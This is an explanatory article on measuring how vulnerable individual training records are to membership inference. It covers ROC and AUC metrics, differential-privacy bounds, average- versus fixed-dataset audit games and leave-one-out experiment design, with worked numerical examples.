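# Measuring how vulnerable a single training record is to membership inference: leave-one-out and shadow-model methods

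## Membership inference and the risk to one record

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record, or a good part of it, and has some way of using the trained model.

Knowing whether a record was in the training data is often of little value. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* that membership may be harmless to reveal when the data came from the general population, but that it reveals medical information when the data came from a single disease or clinic. Their example is a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so anyone who can show that a person's blood test was included learns the diagnosis.

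Membership inference concerns the people whose records are in the training data, not people in general. A model may uncover a link between a visible trait and a genetic disease, and anyone can then apply that link to people whose records the model's builder never had. No choice of training records would prevent this. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) therefore set such inferences aside and asked what a model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about any other record from the same population.

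### What the attacker sees

In the usual setting, called black-box access, the attacker can only query the model under attack (the target model). For example, a hospital's model might take a chest radiograph and return a 78% chance of pneumonia. A classifier with more classes returns one probability per class, and these add up to 1. The attacker submits the record and reads the probability for its correct label, which is the model's confidence. Many attacks need only this one query to the target model.

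A model's confidence carries information about membership because training raises its confidence in the correct labels of the training records. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on those records, and for most classifiers the error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so reducing the error raises that probability. Only part of the improvement carries over to new records, and a large gap between performance on training records and on new ones is called overfitting. Shokri and colleagues observed this effect in models that Google's prediction service built from shoppers' purchase histories. When the shoppers were sorted into two classes, the model was right on 99.9% of training records and 98.4% of unseen ones. The attack's precision, the share of its "member" verdicts that were correct, was 0.505, where guessing gives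 0.5. With 100 classes, accuracy on unseen records fell to 65.9% and precision rose to 0.935.

High confidence alone does not show that a record was in the training data. Any competent classifier will give high confidence to a sharp photograph of a truck, whether or not it trained on that photograph, but it tends to give low confidence to a mislabelled photograph unless it trained on it. It is therefore more useful to compare the outputs of different models for the same record. The record in question is the target record, a model trained with it is an IN model, and a model trained without it is an OUT model. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2018) describes the attacker as choosing between two hypotheses, that the target model is IN or that it is OUT, each with its own distribution of likely outputs. The attacker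 can choose reliably when the distributions barely overlap. According to the paper, this happens when the record's influence on the model is unusual, which is different from its being strong. A record with a near-duplicate in the data may affect the model a good deal, but removing it changes little because the near-duplicate has the same effect.

The attacker has only one target model to query, so they cannot observe either spread. Instead, they usually train shadow models, which imitate the target model but have training data the attacker knows. The attacker uses the outputs of the shadow models and the target model to compute a membership score, which is higher when membership looks more likely, and declares the record a member if the score passes a threshold. Attacks differ mostly in how they compute the score.

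### Measuring success against one record

An auditor has an advantage over an attacker because the auditor trains the models, knows which are IN and which are OUT, and can count how often the attack is right. Suppose there are four of each, and the membership score is the model's confidence on the target record. The IN models give 0.97, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62, and the OUT models give 0.88, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.45.

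With the threshold at 0.80, the attack gets three of the four IN models right and one of the four OUT models wrong. The true-positive rate (TPR), the share of IN models for which the attack answers "member", is 0.75. The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of OUT models for which it wrongly gives the same answer, is 0.25. Moving the threshold trades one against the other:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
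|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen IN model gives a higher score than a randomly chosen OUT model. Here the IN model has the higher score in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

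*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) uses another summary, the attacker's advantage, which is TPR minus FPR. Every row of the table has an advantage of 0.5, but the rows would suit very different attackers. Suppose the same rates held for everyone on a list of 100 people, one of whom was in the training data. At a threshold of 0.60, the attack would catch that person and wrongly name about 50 others. At 0.90, it would have a 50% chance of catching that person and would wrongly name nobody. Researchers therefore often report the TPR at a low fixed FPR, such as 1% or 0.1%, alongside or instead of the AUC.

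### The ceiling that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy (DP) limits how well any such attack can do. A randomised training procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible results, the probability of a result in that set from one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability from the other, plus δ. Small values of ε and δ mean that adding or removing any one record barely changes the distribution of trained models. Now let the set be all the models for which the attack answers "member". The first probability is then the TPR, the second is the FPR, and the definition turns into

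$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attack with an FPR of 1% cannot have a TPR above about 2.7%. With ε = 8, the upper limit at that FPR is far above 100%, so it does not restrict the TPR. Setting δ to zero and subtracting the FPR from both sides of the inequality shows that the advantage cannot exceed e^ε − 1, a bound that Yeom and colleagues proved.

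Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) showed in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if the inequality, and its mirror image with IN and OUT exchanged, hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every decision rule. Auditors use this result to test claimed values of ε and δ. As Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, an attack whose rates violate the inequality falsifies the claimed values. An attack whose rates satisfy it does not confirm them, since the attack may be weak or aimed at the wrong record.

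Small counts can easily mislead, so an audit has to allow for sampling error before it can refute a DP claim. In the eight models above, the threshold of 0.90 gives a TPR of 0.5 at an FPR of zero. If these were the true rates, they would refute every DP claim with δ below 0.5. But a threshold with a true FPR of 0.25 will produce no false positives among four OUT models about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

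### Why one trained model is not enough

With a single trained model, the auditor has even less evidence. The attack gives one answer about whether the target record was in the training data, and that answer is right or wrong. Random guessing is right half the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the record is vulnerable. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) argue about which source of randomness an evaluation should use, but they assume it needs one because the result for a record would otherwise be binary.

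An evaluator can still get a rate from one model by attacking thousands of records and counting the correct answers. Most evaluations have worked this way because training is expensive. But a rate over records doesn't show which of them the attack would identify a second time. It can also hide high risk to individual records. Knolle and colleagues measured each record across 200 models and found near-perfect attack success for some patients in datasets where the overall figure was close to guessing.

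Evidence from language models suggests that the membership inference result for one record can change considerably when the model is retrained. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models in the style of GPT-2. They used the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which compares how likely a model's output is under a record's IN and OUT distributions. For a model with 140 million parameters, they estimated the probability that the attack would correctly identify each training record as a member. For many records, this probability was close to 0.5. The standard deviation averaged 0.143, enough for the attack's decision to change with the random seed that sets the order of the training batches, or with the choice of target model. A single run would therefore have classified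 these records as exposed or safe more or less arbitrarily.

Attack results also vary by chance with the attacker's own models. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports that instances of the same attack, built with different seeds and aimed at the same target model, detect different sets of members. Strict thresholds do not remove this variation. In the experiments of *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), LiRA identified some records as vulnerable because just one of 128 IN models had unusually high confidence on them. That run had no false positives, but most of these detections did not recur under other seeds.

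A record's vulnerability is a frequency measured over repeated trainings. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi et al., 2021) defines the measurement as a game. A challenger trains one model with the target record and one without it, then tosses a coin to choose which model to give an adversary, who must tell which one it is. The challenger repeats this many times, with fresh randomness in each round, and the adversary's true positive and false positive rates across the rounds measure the leakage. These rates describe the training procedure as applied to that record. The model a hospital releases is a single draw from that procedure and may expose the record more or less than is typical.

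### From pooled DNA to single records

Membership inference began in genetics. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) tested whether a given person's DNA was in a sample pooled from many people. At each of hundreds of thousands of points where human genomes commonly differ, they checked whether the person's genotype was closer to the mixture or to a reference population, then added up the differences. Each difference reveals almost nothing on its own, but the total identified people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. In some two-person mixtures it also flagged a contributor's parents, an early case of the near-twin problem. The method works just as well on the summary frequencies that genetic studies had been publishing, partly to hide their participants' identities. Long and colleagues recount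 that the US National Institutes of Health responded by removing such data from public websites.

Shokri and colleagues applied membership inference to trained models, where the attacker has no published frequencies to compare against. They trained shadow models, labelled each output "in" or "out" according to whether the record was in the shadow model's training data, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. Guépin and colleagues credit the introduction of shadow modelling to earlier work by Ateniese and colleagues. Against models trained on 10,000 purchase records in 100 classes, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's. On the Adult dataset, which uses census records to answer a yes-or-no question about income, the attack's precision was 0.503, about the same as guessing. The Adult model barely overfitted, with 84.8% accuracy on training data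 and 84.2% on test data, which could suggest that a model that generalises well poses no risk to the people whose data it was trained on.

Earlier results had suggested that overfitting was not the only cause of leakage. Google's purchase model leaked more than an Amazon model that was more overfitted. Yeom and colleagues then proved that overfitting is sufficient for an attack but not necessary. Under certain assumptions, someone who tampers with the training algorithm can make it reveal exact membership while the model generalises nearly as well as before. However, their formal experiment draws both the dataset and the record at random, so the advantage it measures is an average over all records. Long and colleagues looked at individual records instead. In models that did not overfit, including models trained on the Adult data, they found a handful of records that an attacker could identify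 with high precision, so an attack that fails on average could still be serious for a few people.

### What the auditor has to decide

An auditor who wants a figure for one record first has to choose what to hold fixed between rounds of the game, and this choice restricts later ones. The auditor can vary the randomness of training alone, keeping every other record the same, or vary the other records as well. Ye and colleagues stress that the resulting figures mean different things.

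Whether the other records stay fixed or vary largely determines which models to train. If they stay fixed, each new target record needs new models, whereas models trained on random subsets can be used for all the records. The auditor then decides which output to use, whether to compare it with shadow models, and whether to report an AUC or a TPR at some low FPR, and with what margin of error. Finally, the auditor checks that the IN and OUT models differ only in the target record and whatever was deliberately allowed to vary, and that a record that looks exposed in one batch of models also looks exposed in a second batch trained from scratch.

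## Choosing what to hold fixed

Each round of a membership inference game involves a target record, the other training records, and a random seed for training. The challenger can redraw each of these every round or keep it the same, and the attack's success rate is an average over whatever the challenger redraws. Ye and colleagues define four games that differ in this choice:

| Fixed in every round | Redrawn in every round | What the success rate describes |
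|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Target record, other records, seed | The training method, averaged over people and datasets |
| One trained model | Target record | That model, averaged over people |
| Target record | Other records, seed | The record's average-dataset risk |
| Target record and other records | Seed | The record's fixed-dataset risk |

### Who needs which game

When nothing is fixed, the challenger draws a dataset from a large population, trains a model on it, and shows the adversary the model and either a random member of the dataset or a random non-member. A developer comparing two training methods may want the adversary's average success in this experiment, because it doesn't depend on any particular model or person. But the average can hide a large risk to a few people. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*,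 cite a result by Aerni and colleagues in which the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% averaged 4% over the population but reached 99.9% for individual records.

A data holder about to release one particular model can keep that model fixed and vary only the record. This produces a rate over records and gives no figure for any one person. A white paper from the Vector Institute describes a competition with this design, in which participants attacked 20 models that generate artificial bank transactions. For each model, they received 200 real records and had to identify the 100 it had trained on. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links this kind of rate to data protection law, where the EU standard is whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single a person out. The rate also takes little compute to measure. Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023),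 in *Epsilon*, propose a privacy metric for a single trained model that requires no retraining.

To get a rate for one person, the challenger must keep that person's record fixed and train many models. If the challenger picks new other records in every round, the rate is the record's average-dataset risk. Jälkö and colleagues define per-record vulnerability this way, reasoning that the attacker doesn't know the rest of the training data. If the challenger keeps the other records the same, only the training seed changes, and the rate is the record's fixed-dataset risk.

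An auditor testing a differential privacy (DP) claim normally fixes both the record and the data, and can craft them to be as revealing as possible. Ye and colleagues note that the game then closely resembles the definition of DP, which covers every dataset, including the worst one. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* describes such audits as complementary to DP because they give a lower bound on the risk, while DP gives an upper bound.

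Redrawing the data does not make a DP audit invalid, but it does make it weaker. The inequality TPR ≤ e^ε FPR + δ has to hold for each dataset D, so it also holds after averaging both sides:

$$\mathbb{E}_D[\text{TPR}_D] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_D[\text{FPR}_D] + \delta.$$

An attack that violates the averaged inequality therefore also refutes the claim. But averaging can hide a violation in a single dataset. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, for example, an FPR of 10% allows a TPR of at most 27%. Suppose the attack reaches a TPR of 50% in one dataset out of ten and does no better than guessing (a TPR of 10%) in the other nine. The average TPR is then 14%, which is within the limit, even though the result on the one dataset would refute the claim.

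### How far the two figures for one record differ

The choice between average-dataset and fixed-dataset risk matters much only if a record's exposure varies substantially between datasets. Guépin and colleagues tested whether it does in the first version of *Lost in the Averages* (May 2024). Krčo, Guépin and colleagues (2025) revised the paper for a workshop at ESORICS, a European computer security conference, under the subtitle *Reassessing Record-Specific Privacy Risk Evaluation*. The first version calls the two setups "average" and "specific", and the revision calls them "traditional" and "model-seeded".

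Most of the experiments test attacks on synthetic data generators, which learn the patterns in a table of real people's records and produce artificial records to publish in its place. The researchers used two generators, Synthpop and Baynet, and two census datasets, Adult and a UK sample. Each target dataset had 1,000 records. For each target record, they trained 1,000 models per setup, half with the record (IN) and half without it (OUT). In the average setup, each model trained on its own random dataset, drawn from a pool of 15,222 records for Adult and 27,193 for the UK census. In the specific setup, the 500 IN models all trained on the target dataset, and the 500 OUT models trained on the same dataset with the target record swapped for a random one.

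Both setups used the same attack. It counts how many synthetic records match the target record on various subsets of attributes, and it uses 1,000 shadow models to learn how those counts differ between IN and OUT models. The shadow models were trained on separate data, so the attacker never saw the target dataset in either setup.

To compare the setups, the researchers called a record high-risk if the attack's AUC against it was above a threshold t, and computed a miss rate:

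$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{number of records with } R_{\text{fixed}} > t \text{ and } R_{\text{avg}} \le t}{\text{number of records with } R_{\text{fixed}} > t}$$

Here R_fixed and R_avg are the AUCs from the specific and average setups. The miss rate is thus the share of high-risk records that an auditor would rate low-risk after using the average setup. With t = 0.8, the two versions of the paper give these figures:

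| Data and target model | 2024 version | 2025 workshop version |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, Synthpop | 94% | 94% |
| Adult, Baynet | 73% | 73% |
| UK census, Synthpop | 94% | 94% |
| UK census, Baynet | 67% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, image classifier | 40% | not reported |
| Adult, neural network classifier | 100% | not reported |

The classifier experiments used LiRA instead of the query-based attack, with 256 evaluation models for CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs) and 500 for Adult. The workshop version covers only synthetic data, so the 40% figure for CIFAR-10 comes only from the 2024 version. That version also reports a 67% miss rate for CIFAR-10 when it uses TPR at an FPR of 10% instead of AUC and sets the high-risk threshold at 0.6.

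These high miss rates make the typical difference between the fixed-dataset and average-dataset AUCs look larger than it is. A record whose AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.79 counts as a miss, just like one whose AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.6. For Adult and Synthpop, the root-mean-square difference between the two AUCs was 0.07. They differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of the records, and by 0.26 at most. The Adult classifier had a miss rate of 100%, but a root-mean-square difference of only 0.05.

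Averaging pulls extreme records towards the middle, which causes much of the miss rate. In a sample of 500 Adult records from the 2024 version, the mean AUC under Synthpop was 0.60 in both setups, but the standard deviation across records was 0.092 with fixed data and 0.060 with redrawn data. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore about two standard deviations above the mean with fixed data and more than three with redrawn data, where hardly any record can pass it. Consistent with this, Krčo and colleagues found that the miss rate rises with the threshold, though even at 0.6 it was above 20% in every generator experiment. The miss rate does not count the opposite error, where a record looks exposed on average but is fairly safe in the data holder's actual dataset.

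Even so, a data holder usually runs this kind of audit to find the most exposed people, and the average setup missed most of them. The workshop version gives the example of one Adult record with an average-dataset AUC of 0.62. When the researchers placed it in 15 random datasets and measured its fixed-dataset risk in each, the AUC ranged from about 0.5 to about 0.8.

This is probably because a record's exposure depends on its neighbours. One sample of 1,000 people may include only one 25-year-old widower, while another includes four. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) notes that a record may be absent from the training data while a near-copy of it is present. When the other records are redrawn for each model, some OUT models are trained on a near-copy and others aren't, so the evaluation mixes the two cases. Fixing the other records avoids this, because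 the near-copy is then in every model's training data or in none.

Larger datasets should reduce the problem, because a person who is unusual in one large sample will probably be unusual in the next. The 2024 version offers this as a possible explanation for the lower miss rate on CIFAR-10, where the target dataset had 10,000 images. The workshop version tests it with 20 Adult records and datasets of 200 to 10,000 records. The gap between the two AUCs shrank as the datasets grew but did not close. However, the attack also got weaker, and the AUCs have less room to differ as they approach 0.5, so it is hard to tell how much of the shrinking comes from records remaining outliers.

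### Is average-dataset risk the mean of fixed-dataset risks?

Guépin and colleagues argued that a record's average-dataset risk is the mean of its fixed-dataset risks over all the datasets it could have been in. Whether this is true depends on the metric.

It is exactly true for the TPR and the FPR at a fixed threshold. If s is the membership score and γ the threshold, then

$$\text{TPR}_{\text{avg}}(\gamma) = \Pr[s_{\text{IN}} \ge \gamma] = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\Pr(s_{\text{IN}} \ge \gamma \mid D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_D[\text{TPR}_D(\gamma)],$$

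and the same steps work for the FPR with OUT models. Krčo and colleagues state the result in this form and add a bound on the sampling error. With 500 OUT models, for example, the measured FPR will be within about 0.06 of the true one at least 95% of the time.

The AUC behaves differently because it compares pairs of models. In the fixed-data game, the IN model and the OUT model in a pair always share the same other records. In the average game they usually come from different datasets, D and D′:

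$$\text{AUC}_{\text{avg}} = \Pr[s_{\text{IN}}(D) > s_{\text{OUT}}(D')], \qquad \text{mean fixed AUC} = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\Pr(s_{\text{IN}}(D) > s_{\text{OUT}}(D) \mid D)\big].$$

Suppose there are only two possible datasets, A and B, and the seed has no effect on the scores. In A, the IN models score 0.4 and the OUT models 0.3. In B, they score 0.8 and 0.7. The fixed-dataset AUC is 1 in both, so the mean is 1. Pooling the scores gives an AUC of 0.75, because IN models from A score lower than OUT models from B.

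The average-dataset AUC can also be higher than the mean of the per-dataset AUCs. Suppose A contains a near-copy of the target record, so that IN and OUT models both score 0.5 and the AUC is 0.5. B has no near-copy, and its IN models score 0.6 and its OUT models 0.4, for an AUC of 1. The mean is 0.75. When the scores are pooled, the IN model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs and ties in the fourth, so the average-dataset AUC is 0.875. An auditor therefore can't assume that the average-dataset AUC is a cautious estimate of the mean.

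TPR at a chosen FPR has the same difficulty, since each dataset may need a different threshold to reach the same FPR, such as 10%. Jälkö and colleagues found an equivalent problem when evaluators pool scores from many records. A single threshold gives the records different FPRs, which can distort a comparison of training methods or defences.

The 2024 version tested the claim for the AUC and for TPR at a chosen FPR. If the average figure is the mean of the specific ones, the correlation between the two across records should equal the standard deviation of the average figures divided by that of the specific ones. The correlation and this ratio were within 0.08 in 11 of the 12 combinations of data, model and metric. In the twelfth, the Adult classifier measured by TPR, the two numbers were 0.63 and 0.78. This is decent evidence that the claim is roughly right for these models, but the test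 is easy to pass, because the two numbers match whenever a record with a 0.1 higher average AUC has, on the whole, a 0.1 higher specific AUC, and that can happen even if the average figure isn't a mean.

### What the attacker knows

The usual objection to fixing the data is that few attackers know all the other training records. Ye and colleagues describe a leave-one-out attack in which the adversary knows these records and trains OUT models on exactly them. They consider this assumption acceptable for privacy auditing but possibly too strong in practice.

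Knowing all the other training records makes an attack much stronger. In Ye and colleagues' experiment on shoppers' purchase records, the leave-one-out attack recognised 81.6% of 500 training records at a false positive rate (FPR) of about 5%. An attack that had only other data from the same population, and set a separate threshold for each record, recognised 20.4%. Ye and colleagues also tried using the target model to label fresh population data and training imitation models on it, which should roughly reproduce the effect of the unknown training data. This attack recognised 18.0%. At an FPR of about 30%, it recognised 78.0%, compared with 73.0% for the population-based attack and 96.8% for the leave-one-out attack. So an attacker who lacks the other records can't easily compensate, at least with this method.

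But an evaluator can fix the data without telling the attacker what they are. Krčo and colleagues stress this point. According to them, earlier work had used the fixed-data game only for attackers who know everything except the target record's membership, whereas their own attacker has nothing but separate data from the same population. The 2024 version tried both kinds of attacker in both setups, on 500 Adult records with Synthpop. The mean AUCs were:

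| | Attacker with separate data only | Attacker who knows the evaluation data |
|---|---|---|
| Other records fixed | 0.601 | 0.792 |
| Other records redrawn | 0.600 | 0.636 |

For the weaker attacker, fixing the data changed which records looked exposed but did not change the mean AUC. A developer who only wants the mean over many records could therefore have redrawn the data here and got the same result. For the stronger attacker, knowing the one dataset that every model shares raised the mean AUC by 0.19, while knowing the many datasets of the average setup raised it by less than 0.04. An evaluation with redrawn data could therefore badly underestimate the risk from an insider, such as a former employee with an old copy of the database.

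The objection still holds in a subtler form, because the AUC covers every possible threshold but, as Ye and colleagues point out, a real attacker has to pick one. In the example with scores of 0.4 and 0.3 in dataset A and 0.8 and 0.7 in dataset B, a fixed-dataset AUC of 1 suggests that the attacker always succeeds. But an attacker who doesn't know which dataset the model trained on can't tell whether to put the threshold at 0.35 or 0.75. At 0.75, the attack works perfectly on B and never detects anyone in A. An auditor who relies on a fixed-dataset AUC therefore assumes that the attacker knows where to put the threshold, even when the attack itself uses no knowledge of the data. To model a realistic outsider, the auditor can instead choose the threshold using shadow models trained on other data, then report the TPR and FPR at that threshold with the target data fixed.

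### Which risk to report

Krčo and colleagues recommend the fixed-data game for any dataset size and call the average figure misleading. They are right in the case of a data holder about to release a model or a synthetic dataset, because the people in the data face the risk from that particular dataset. A patient can be exposed in it even if most other samples would have hidden them.

The average figure is better when the dataset is going to change. A hospital that retrains every month on new admissions can't rely on a figure calculated for last January's patients. Similarly, when someone is deciding whether to join a study that is still recruiting, nobody yet knows who the other participants will be. In these cases, the variation between datasets is part of the risk. However, the evaluator normally has to redraw datasets from a finite pool, which makes them too similar to each other. Jälkö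 and colleagues show that this inflates the estimated vulnerability.

Redrawing the data also takes less computation. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) calls the leave-one-out attack computationally intensive. Guépin and colleagues needed between 1.2 and 4.2 hours of processor time per record to build the attack and run both setups on the synthetic data generators, which are small models. For a large neural network, an auditor may be able to run fixed-data experiments for only a handful of records.

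An auditor with enough computing power can also measure a record's fixed-dataset risk in several datasets, as the workshop version did with its single Adult record. The spread of the results, unlike a single average, shows how much the risk depends on the other people in the data. If the AUC stays near 0.6 in all 15 datasets, the choice of game hardly matters for that record. If it ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, the auditor should report the figure for the dataset that the data holder will use.

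### Papers that use "leave-one-out" differently

The term "leave-one-out" doesn't always mean that the other records were fixed. Ye and colleagues use it for an attack by someone who knows all the other records. Krčo and colleagues use it for the game with fixed data, whatever the attacker knows. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) says that LiRA exploits the "expected leave-one-out generalization gap", meaning the average difference that one record makes across training sets. LiRA's shadow models usually train on random subsets, so the other records change from model to model.

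Readers can therefore tell which risk a paper reports by checking its methods section for how the OUT models' training sets were built. The figure is a fixed-dataset risk if every OUT model was trained on the same data apart from the target record or its replacement, and an average-dataset risk if each was trained on its own random sample.

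## Running a leave-one-out experiment

A leave-one-out experiment measures a record's fixed-dataset risk by comparing models trained on the full dataset with models trained on the same dataset without that record.

### The procedure

The auditor first settles everything that both groups will share: the other records, the training code, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Retuning the settings for the OUT models would add a second difference between the groups. The experiment then has five steps:

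1. Train m IN models on the full dataset, each with a different random seed.
2. Train m OUT models on the same dataset with the target record removed or replaced, again with a different seed for each.
3. Query all 2m models on the target record, and save the outputs at the precision an attacker would see.
4. Convert each output into a membership score.
5. Compare every IN score with every OUT score to get the AUC (a tie counts as half), and move a threshold through the scores to get the TPR at each FPR.

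The m² pairs share models, so the AUC's precision depends on m, not on the number of pairs. To choose the number of models, Guépin and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation ten times for each of ten Adult records, using between 100 and 2,000 models. With 1,000 models (m = 500), the AUC's standard deviation across repeats was about 0.01. For a small neural network classifier, they accepted a standard deviation of 0.02 with 500 models, partly to keep the main experiments feasible.

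If an attack relies on shadow models, the auditor should train them separately from the models used to evaluate the attack. If the auditor uses the same OUT models to set the attack's threshold and to count its false positives, the measured FPR will be close to the target even if the attack would do worse on a fresh model.

### A regression example

In least-squares regression, the effect of leaving out one record has an exact formula. Take a model with one feature x and no intercept, so that its prediction is a slope times x, and suppose that the squares of the other records' x values sum to 96. The target record's leverage is then

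$$h = \frac{x^2}{96 + x^2}.$$

Leverage is the weight that the record's own label gets in the model's prediction for it. If y is the label, the IN model predicts

$$\hat{y}_{\text{in}} = (1-h)\,\hat{y}_{\text{out}} + h\,y.$$

Subtracting both sides from y gives e_in = (1 − h) e_out, where e is the label minus the prediction. Including the record therefore moves the prediction towards the label by h times e_out.

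A target with x = 2 has a leverage of 4/100, or 0.04, and one with x = 9.8 has a leverage of about 0.5. Suppose the slope without the target is 3 and each label is 10 above the OUT prediction. For x = 2, the OUT model predicts 6 and the IN model predicts 6.4. For x = 9.8, the OUT model predicts 29.4 and the IN model predicts 34.4.

Now suppose that the model's owner adds Gaussian noise to each released prediction. Since the IN prediction is higher, the attacker can use the released number itself as the membership score. With d for the shift divided by the noise's standard deviation, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the AUC is Φ(d/√2) and the TPR at an FPR of 1% is Φ(d − 2.33):

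| Noise (standard deviation) | AUC, x = 2 | TPR at 1% FPR, x = 2 | AUC, x = 9.8 | TPR at 1% FPR, x = 9.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7% | 0.96 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 2.7% | above 0.999 | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 37% | 1 | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

A record's exposure depends on its error as well as its leverage. If the record at x = 9.8 lay exactly on the line that the other records produce, e_out would be zero and including the record would change nothing. At x = 2, an error of 125 would move the prediction as far as an error of 10 does at x = 9.8. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* derives the expected gap between the OUT loss and the IN loss for linear regression with Gaussian data, with the other records redrawn. The gap is roughly proportional to the leverage times the squared distance of the label from the true line, and it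 shrinks in proportion to the number of records. The paper also extends the leverage calculation to the last layer of neural networks.

### Removing the target or replacing it

Removing the record comes closest to measuring what most people in a dataset would want to know, which is what changes if they don't take part. But it also makes the OUT dataset one record smaller, which can affect training in other ways. Suppose the full dataset has 10,001 records and the training code processes them in batches of 100. Unless the code drops incomplete batches, each IN model makes one more update per pass than each OUT model, computed from a single record. The auditor may then be measuring the effect of the extra update along with that of the record.

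Replacing the target record instead of removing it keeps the training sets the same size. For this reason, Krčo and colleagues implement their fixed-data game with replacement, although they define it with removal. For each OUT model, they draw a new replacement at random from records outside the target dataset. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, by Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, includes replacement in the definition of the game. The challenger draws two records and trains a model on one of them plus a shared set of others, and the adversary must decide whether the model was trained on the first record.

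However, the replacement also affects the model. In the regression example, suppose the target and its replacement both have x = 2. If the replacement's label is 10 above the line, like the target's, the OUT model predicts 6.4, the same as the IN model, so the target looks perfectly safe. If the replacement's label is 10 below the line, the OUT model predicts 5.6 and the gap doubles to 0.8.

Drawing a new replacement for each OUT model averages over such cases, but it spreads out the OUT scores. This spread lowers the AUC more when the other noise is small. Suppose half of the replacements lie 10 above the line and half 10 below. With a noise standard deviation of 2, the AUC is 0.56, the same as with removal. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it falls from 0.92 to 0.75. Most real replacements would fit the line better than these and have less effect.

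Guépin and colleagues took the agreement between their average and specific figures as a sign that sampling the replacement has only a minor effect, but that comparison can't isolate the effect. An auditor could check more directly by choosing, say, 20 replacements, training 25 OUT models with each, and seeing whether scores differ more between replacements than between seeds with the same replacement. Using one replacement throughout would remove the extra spread, but the result would then describe only the contrast between the target record and that replacement.

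In a DP audit, the privacy claim being tested determines how the two datasets should differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) lists three common definitions of neighbouring datasets. Under "add/remove", one dataset has an extra record. Under "edit", one record replaces another. Under "zero-out", a special blank record replaces the target, which keeps the datasets the same size without adding anyone else's data. An auditor who controls the training code can imitate zero-out by keeping the target's slot in its batch but making it contribute nothing to the update.

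A replacement experiment can make a true add/remove claim look false. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so with δ = 0 the factor e^ε applies twice, and a procedure with ε = 1 under add/remove guarantees only ε = 2 under replacement. At an FPR of 1%, this raises the highest permitted TPR from 2.7% to 7.4%. A TPR of 5% in a replacement experiment would therefore be consistent with the claim, even though it exceeds the add/remove limit.

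The difference also matters to people who rely on the guarantee, because an attacker who already knows that someone is in the data may want to learn one of that person's attributes, which requires telling apart two versions of the same record. *Beyond Membership* (2025) audited deep learning with DP against such attacks and found more leakage than expected from the add/remove figure.

### Which randomness to allow

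The last row of the regression table has an AUC of 1 for both records. Least squares is deterministic, so without added noise every OUT model predicts exactly 6 for the record at x = 2 and every IN model predicts exactly 6.4. An attacker who knows the other records can calculate both numbers and see which one the target model returns. This would work even if the two predictions differed by only one millionth, as long as the attacker sees enough decimal places. A deterministic procedure that gives a different model when the record is included can't satisfy DP with any δ below 1, because there is an attack on it with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

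A leave-one-out AUC therefore compares the record's effect with the randomness in training, and the auditor decides how much randomness to include. A sensible rule is to vary whatever would vary in the data holder's real training run and would be unknown to the attacker. For a neural network, this usually includes the initial weights, the order of the batches, and any random cropping or flipping of images (augmentation). If the data holder trains with DP, it also includes the noise the training algorithm adds, since the privacy guarantee depends on that noise.

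Guépin and colleagues describe the initial weights as their only source of randomness. Varying only the weights is enough to produce a rate, but fixing the batch order can bias the rate for a particular record. If the target always comes in the last batch, every IN model has only just trained on it and may fit it unusually well. If it always comes early in each pass, later updates may have partly undone its effect. Fixing the augmentation can also bias the rate, because every IN model then sees the same crops of the target, which may happen to be very close to the image the attacker submits.

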